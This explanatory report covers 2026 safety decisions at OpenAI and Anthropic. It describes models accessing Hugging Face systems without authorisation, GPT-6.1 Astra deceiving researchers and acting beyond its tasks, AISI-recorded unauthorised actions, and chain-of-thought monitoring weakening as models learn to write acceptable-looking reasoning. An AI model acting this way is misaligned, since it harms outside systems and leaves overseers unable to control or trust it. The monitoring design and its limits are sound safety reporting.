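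This is evidence that a successful lab can put safety ahead of speed, because Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic could also afford the step fairly easily, since it could go on selling its existing models and had just raised $81 billion. It wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but it will itself try a wait of only 14 days. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that morning, so investors did not seem to expect much harm to the business.

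Success may even have made the delay easier. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices because job candidates and customers ask its rivals to match it, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Its decisions to hold back Claude in 2022 and to refuse the Defense Department support this claim, but they don't show whether it would stop for a year if safety required it.

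Anthropic also had other reasons to call for a slowdown that autumn. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting The New York Times, noted that an employee had resigned over safety only days before the September essay. Anthropic had warned in its S-1 that staff who had joined for the safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also have helped Anthropic because its growth had just weakened, but many others shared its stated concern about self-improving AI, so that concern need not have been a pretext.

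The essays did not win back many of Anthropic's critics. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters had demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company, some because they thought it had pushed the whole industry towards self-improving AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the legislative proposals outside the company. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

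## Safety incidents and new priorities at OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI has repeatedly set up, closed and moved safety units since 2021. The table lists the main ones, apart from the trust and safety staff who deal with abuse of its products.

| Unit | Task | Dates | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft | Reviewing models before release | From 2021 | In use until at least 2023 |
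| Alignment team | Making models pursue what people intend | By 2020 to July 2023 | Most members joined Superalignment |
| Safety Systems | Safety of released models | From 2023 | OpenAI put it under a research executive in July 2026 |
| Superalignment | Aligning superhuman AI | July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved it after its leaders resigned |
| Preparedness | Assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from new models | From late 2023 | OpenAI split its work by subject in July 2026 but denies disbanding it |
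| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world could handle more powerful AI | Until October 2024 | OpenAI disbanded it |
| Safety and Security Committee | Advising the board on critical safety decisions | From May 2024 | No reported closure |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping OpenAI's work tied to its stated mission | 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved it |

The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, which focused on much more capable future systems, both ended in 2024. Teams that check models around release have lasted longer, probably because a company with frequent launches keeps needing them.

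OpenAI's Preparedness team applies the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework for catastrophic risks. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting on their own, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and its politics. The team's leaders changed often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who was alarmed when OpenAI reassigned one leader, Aleksander Mądry. The former employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

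Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would lead the Safety and Security Committee, as Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). He would therefore help advise on the safety of his own launches.

### Safety joins the research division

After OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment in February 2026, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. He left in July after nearly nine years at the company and did not give one specific reason, according to Ainauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report.

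In March, Altman handed responsibility for safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In July, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. Stan noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

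The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead it, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The disagreement is about whether specialists doing this work in different teams still amount to a Preparedness team.

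OpenAI described the change to Preparedness as streamlining. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later gave a better argument for combining safety and research, although he was not discussing the reorganisation. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that progress on alignment and monitoring had generally come with progress in AI as a whole. For example, RLHF helped create the first AI assistants, and researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in writing. If he is right, safety researchers benefit from working beside the people who build the next model. The Next Web also wrote that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and then ignore them.

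But a separate team can assess all of a model's risks together, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible if it misses one. The merger also means the head of safety reports to an executive responsible for research results. Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, repeating a complaint he made in 2024.

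OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment and put Chen in charge of safety before the summer's main safety incident, so the incident cannot have caused the reorganisation. Commercial pressure is a more likely reason. By August, Anthropic had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion and OpenAI about $40 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). OpenAI was closing side projects, combining the teams for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and preparing for a possible public share offering. If this pressure also affected the safety units, it came at least as much from Anthropic's success as from OpenAI's own.

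### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

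On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, another unreleased model. A model at that level of the Preparedness Framework may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Other research continued, as did work on customers' products.

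OpenAI's announcement gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for the slowdown, and their effects can be partly separated. OpenAI stopped models from running in its clusters because of the incident, before it had the results for Astra. Astra alone would have required some delay, because the Preparedness Framework had already committed the company to pausing development of a model with critical abilities. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had shown how urgent they were.

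OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give an amount. Experts told Fortune that computing for the incident investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent almost $14 million a day on research computing in 2024, so even the higher figure equals about one day of spending at that rate. Pausing training and rebuilding the research systems probably cost much more.

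Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had also assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not done this earlier, given that it had been talking about models' cyber abilities since February. Brockman replied that earlier models would have found fewer weaknesses, and that some of OpenAI's best engineers had already built a more secure testing environment. That answers part of the criticism, but OpenAI had evidently not protected all its research to the same standard.

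When the paused work resumed, OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects into the new secure environments first, while many other Astra projects waited. Superalignment researchers had complained of receiving the oldest cluster with the worst chips. The restart order was a more concrete sign of priority than most of OpenAI's statements about safety, although the company did not disclose how much compute the projects received.

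### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Until then, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as training its leading models and using them inside the company.

Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

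OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier leading model, use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all other tool use. It estimates that the monitoring uses "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce answers or actions, which happens during reinforcement learning, testing and customer use. Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the extra compute.

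Monitoring needs one unit of compute for every five units of inference it covers. A lab that uses 20% of its compute for monitored inference therefore needs another 4% for monitoring, and a lab that uses 50% needs another 10%. Even a lab that did nothing except monitored inference would use only a sixth of its compute for monitoring.

This 20% differs from the 2023 pledge, which was a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time and was meant for research on superhuman AI. The new 20% is for monitoring work that OpenAI wants to do anyway, most of it intended to make models more capable. The monitoring may help researchers discover how models misbehave, but it does not give them compute for other experiments.

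The pledge was also a fixed amount, whereas monitoring needs more compute as OpenAI runs more monitored work, unless the method becomes more efficient. This makes monitoring harder to neglect gradually, as long as OpenAI keeps the rule. OpenAI later widened the pledge to cover all its safety work, so it could now count monitoring towards the pledge without giving long-term researchers more chips.

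### One model delayed, another shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the worrying test results. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The originally planned release date is not public, so the delay may have been shorter than 27 days.

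For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that can stop staff from using a new model inside the company. The models in the Hugging Face incident had not been released, so a test before public launch would not have protected anyone from them.

The company then decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working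 without human help.

In April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, because users liked it. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercially promising model, because of bad results on alignment tests. The two decisions are only partly comparable, because flattery made ChatGPT more attractive to many users, whereas few businesses would want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could have harmed OpenAI's business as well as other people.

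Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it already had new models to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that month. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer for an improved Astra than OpenAI had planned. These decisions show that safety can delay OpenAI's products by weeks or months, but OpenAI's willingness to accept a much longer delay has not yet been tested.

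### Pachocki's case for a slowdown

Three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published an essay by Pachocki, who argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs followed the same safety standards, which governments, international bodies or independent auditors could enforce.

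Pachocki's main concern was generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour, but that behaviour may not carry over to new situations. They can also train it on text that encourages good values, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to compromise those values when they conflict with the goals. Pachocki thought that OpenAI was making progress on both methods and that GPT-6 Astra was much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He was not confident that alignment would keep improving faster than general ability.

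OpenAI's main way of checking for such failures is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at controlling what they write. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and a model under such supervision may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

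This concern had affected a product well before the 2026 incident. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hid the chain of thought in o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look good to users. Hiding it also made the model harder for competitors to copy, which he called a secondary reason.

Pachocki also thought the strongest argument against slowing down was that defenders need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop malicious or uncontrolled agents. If a lab waits too long, defenders could have weaker tools than attackers. He accepted this danger but did not think it justified racing ahead regardless of the consequences.

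His account also casts doubt on how much ChatGPT changed the direction of OpenAI's research. He wrote that the company had realised around 2017 how important computing power was, and had increasingly concentrated its research on a few methods that improved with more of it. This shift began years before ChatGPT, although the chatbot's success may have made it harder for researchers with other ideas to get chips.

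OpenAI's own use of AI was speeding up while Pachocki called for restraint. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), the company reported the same day that its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of labour from AI agents for every human workday. Fortune reported that people still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

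Pachocki defended building self-improving AI as the only way to stay at the front of the field, but he doubted that greatly accelerating research was right for the field as a whole. Dario Amodei took a similar position at Anthropic that month. A lab that fears losing its lead can sincerely want a collective slowdown even if it speeds up its own work. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, as it had just done, but he did not say how long it would wait if its rivals continued.

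### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International reported that he wanted labs to work with the rigour of nuclear power plants (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He thought the problem was OpenAI's broken culture rather than a missing rule.

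In an essay, Robinson objected to OpenAI's long-standing practice of iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) also covers the essay.

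His argument depends on how much damage each failure does, and how that changes over time. If a company learns enough to halve the number of failures, but each one does three times as much damage, total harm still rises by half. OpenAI's early evidence for iterative deployment came from GPT-3, whose typical failures were spam or offensive text. The same method is much more dangerous if a single failure can affect other companies' computers.

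Robinson gave the Hugging Face incident as an example. The models were still inside OpenAI, so the incident supports a broader criticism of learning through failure better than it supports a criticism of releasing products early. A lab can run dangerous experiments before any customer sees the model, and limiting releases would not solve that problem.

OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices. The summer's pauses and the shelved model support this reply, but Robinson published his essay after all of them and had evidently not changed his mind. He had worked on launches, and his complaint about their pace matches what testers of GPT-4o and o3 had told reporters. However, he was one employee describing a large company, and outsiders cannot easily check its culture.

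### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

By 2 October, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI publicly confirmed the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what they had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

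Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. According to a letter from the three researchers, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

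They sent the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the company's statements about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company.

No one can tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that criminals could use, and working with an outside evaluator does not automatically give an employee permission to share everything. But the company has not publicly described the material or the breach, so its claim that the policy was clear is hard to assess. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. If they did break a rule, they may have done so while trying to make AI safer.

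The dismissals could seriously affect other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Outside investigators depend on employees to explain what happened, and employees who do not know what they can disclose may share less than the rules allow. That would weaken outside scrutiny just as OpenAI was relying on it to investigate its own failure. No evidence has emerged connecting the dismissals to Robinson's resignation.

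### Did the incident matter more than product success?

Products and competition explain OpenAI's changes in the first half of 2026 better than safety incidents do. Tech Brew (2026) reported that research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned in February over advertising in ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI was building an "economic engine" that gave the company strong incentives to override its own rules. OpenAI then closed Sora and concentrated on coding and business customers to catch up with Anthropic.

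From July, the incident led OpenAI to stop some of its most important research, expand its monitoring and move a quarter of its production engineers to security, changes that product success had not prompted. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the incident had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely.

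Anthropic's response suggests that an incident alone is not enough to make a lab pause. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough to continue without slowing, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had more reason to pause because its models had also broken into another company's systems and Astra may have crossed a threshold in OpenAI's written policy. Altman also attributed the pause to models' rapid progress, writing that confidence in safety would "increasingly set the pace of AI progress", according to SmarterX.

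Product success has still shifted more of OpenAI's computing power than monitoring would. By Epoch AI's estimates, the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to serving users rose by about 24 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. If half of OpenAI's compute went to inference that needed monitoring, which is probably an overestimate, the monitoring would take 10% of the total.

The incident and Astra's test results changed the conditions for training and releasing a model more than they changed how OpenAI divided its compute. Brockman said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". He was promoting a new model at the time, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks later, which supports his claim.

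The stricter approach was still in place in November, when OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its requirements were slowing releases. But it had lasted only four months, and OpenAI had released several new models by then. OpenAI also set most of the new rules itself, so it could weaken them if they became too burdensome, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause. In a policy statement that autumn, OpenAI promised to push for international standards on when labs should slow down or halt their work, and accepted that these could hold back more capable models.
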